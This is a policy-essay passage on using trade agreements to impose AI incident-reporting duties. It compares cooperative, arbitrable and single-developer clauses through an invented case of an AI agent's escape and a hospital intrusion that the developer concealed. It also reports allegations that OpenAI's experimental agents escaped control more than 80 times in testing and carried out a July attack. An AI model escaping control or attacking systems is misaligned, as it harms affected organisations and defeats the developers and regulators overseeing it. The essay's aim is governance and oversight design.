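The example is invented, but parts of it resemble allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face days later, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports on the July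 attack and is working constructively with the state.

A and B could have drafted a reporting duty in three ways:

- **Cooperative clause:** the parties endeavour to encourage developers to report serious incidents promptly, and may exchange information about them.
- **Arbitrable clause:** each party shall ensure that developers in its territory report a serious incident to its authorities within 72 hours of discovery, and shall pass the report to the other party within a week if harm crossed the border. A panel can rule on a breach but can't authorise a penalty.
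- **Single-developer procedure:** the same duty applies, but A can also demand a review of one developer, with a joint inspector and penalties on that company.

**The cooperative clause** lets A raise the matter with B. B replies that it has published guidance encouraging developers to report, which is all it promised. B may ask the developer for an explanation, but the developer may decline. A learns little beyond what the hospital already knew. The clause would be more useful for an incident that nobody wanted to hide, because officials would know whom to call.

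The arbitrable clause puts more pressure on B, but slowly. If A requests consultations on day 100, a ruling under a WTO-style timetable would come roughly 13 to 16 months after the escape, and B would then have up to 15 more months to comply. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

A also lacks evidence of when the developer discovered the intrusion. The hospital's logs prove that the intrusion happened, but the 72 hours start when the developer discovers it, and the developer says it knew nothing until the hospital called. The alert and the engineer's messages are on the developer's computers. WTO panels may draw conclusions from a government's refusal to supply evidence, though B could reply that the security exception allows it to refuse.

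Even if the evidence came out, B could argue that it had passed a 72-hour law and that the developer had broken it. That defence should fail if B promised to ensure that developers report, and succeed if B promised only to have such a law. If the agreement used the wording under which the United States lost its case against Guatemala, A would also have to show a sustained or recurring failure that affected trade, which one hospital's loss would not prove. Losing might shame B into fining the developer, but if B did nothing, A would have no further remedy under the agreement.

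**The single-developer procedure** uses the same deadlines as the mechanism for Mexican factories. The hospital complains on day 90, and A takes 30 days to decide that the evidence is credible. On day 120, A asks B for a review and stops signing new public contracts with the developer. B has until day 165 to finish the review. The joint inspector reads the alert logs, interviews the engineer without managers present and establishes that the developer knew on day 2.

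The governments then have ten days to agree on a remedy, which could include a full report, a search for earlier incidents, notice to other victims and protection for the engineer. If they can't agree, A can ask for an expert panel. If the panel finds concealment, A can fine the company or bar it from public contracts.

This version looks by far the best, but the Mexican cases show that a remedy can take far longer than the timetable suggests. The outcome also depends on who A is. Most developers would worry about a pause in public contracts in a large market, but an American company might hardly notice one in a small country, where hospitals could suffer more from losing the product than the company would from losing the sales. If B refused to let the inspector in, A would have only the hospital's evidence and its own power to pause contracts.

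The example shows two weaknesses in the reporting duty. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents, so it should run from when the developer knew or reasonably should have known about the incident. The penalty for hiding an incident should also be much heavier than the penalty for having one, because otherwise managers will have a reason to keep quiet.

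In all three versions, the concealment would also have succeeded if the hospital had noticed nothing. An inspector who could sample logs without a complaint might have discovered it, or the engineer might have reported it through a confidential channel.

### Should AI safety go through trade agreements?

Kushe and Mugdha favour trade agreements because worldwide cooperation is declining and two willing governments can start without waiting for everyone else. In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval trace the first mention of AI in a trade agreement to a 2019 deal between China and Mauritius, and describe a steady increase in such mentions since. Trade agreements also have committees, deadlines and panels that a separate AI treaty would have to create, and they let a government offer market access in exchange for a promise.

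Critics say trade negotiations are too slow to keep up with AI. ASEAN's digital agreement took three years from mandate to signature, and METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier. To allow faster changes, negotiators could put the technical details in an annex that a joint committee can update within weeks. Legislators may dislike letting officials rewrite binding duties without a vote, so the committee's powers would probably have to be narrow.

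A second complaint is that deals between a few countries leave gaps. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted 16 agreements with AI provisions in January 2025, 14 of them from economies in Asia and the Pacific. A developer could train its models in a country that had signed no such agreement. Applying the duty to any model sold in a member's market, wherever it was trained, would cover developers that want those customers, but not one that kept its most dangerous model for internal use, as OpenAI was doing with the experimental models behind the July attack.

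Critics also distrust the trade ministries that write these agreements. The ministries exist to open markets, and the AI and source-code clauses they have written so far reflect that. In October 2023 the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew US backing for digital trade rules under negotiation at the WTO, and later cited AI as a reason to keep room for regulation. AEI's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules* rejects that reasoning. Brookings noted in 2023 that digital trade commitments come with exceptions for legitimate regulation.

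Those exceptions may protect a safety law that a country chooses to pass, but bringing safety officials into the negotiations would help more. Labour policy has a precedent for this in the factory mechanism with Mexico, which the US Department of Labor helps run. The ILO's role in labour clauses also suggests a sensible division of work, in which technical bodies write the safety standard and the trade agreement provides the inspection rights and the penalty. This can't happen until the technical bodies have a standard, but a duty to report incidents could start sooner.

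The hardest objection to answer is that a government that puts a safety duty into a trade deal can later give it up for something else it wants, such as lower tariffs on its cars. The United States may already have bargained with its chip controls on China in this way. Labour clauses have survived many such negotiations, partly because unions and their allies in Congress punish governments that drop them. AI safety does not yet have a constituency with similar experience in trade politics.
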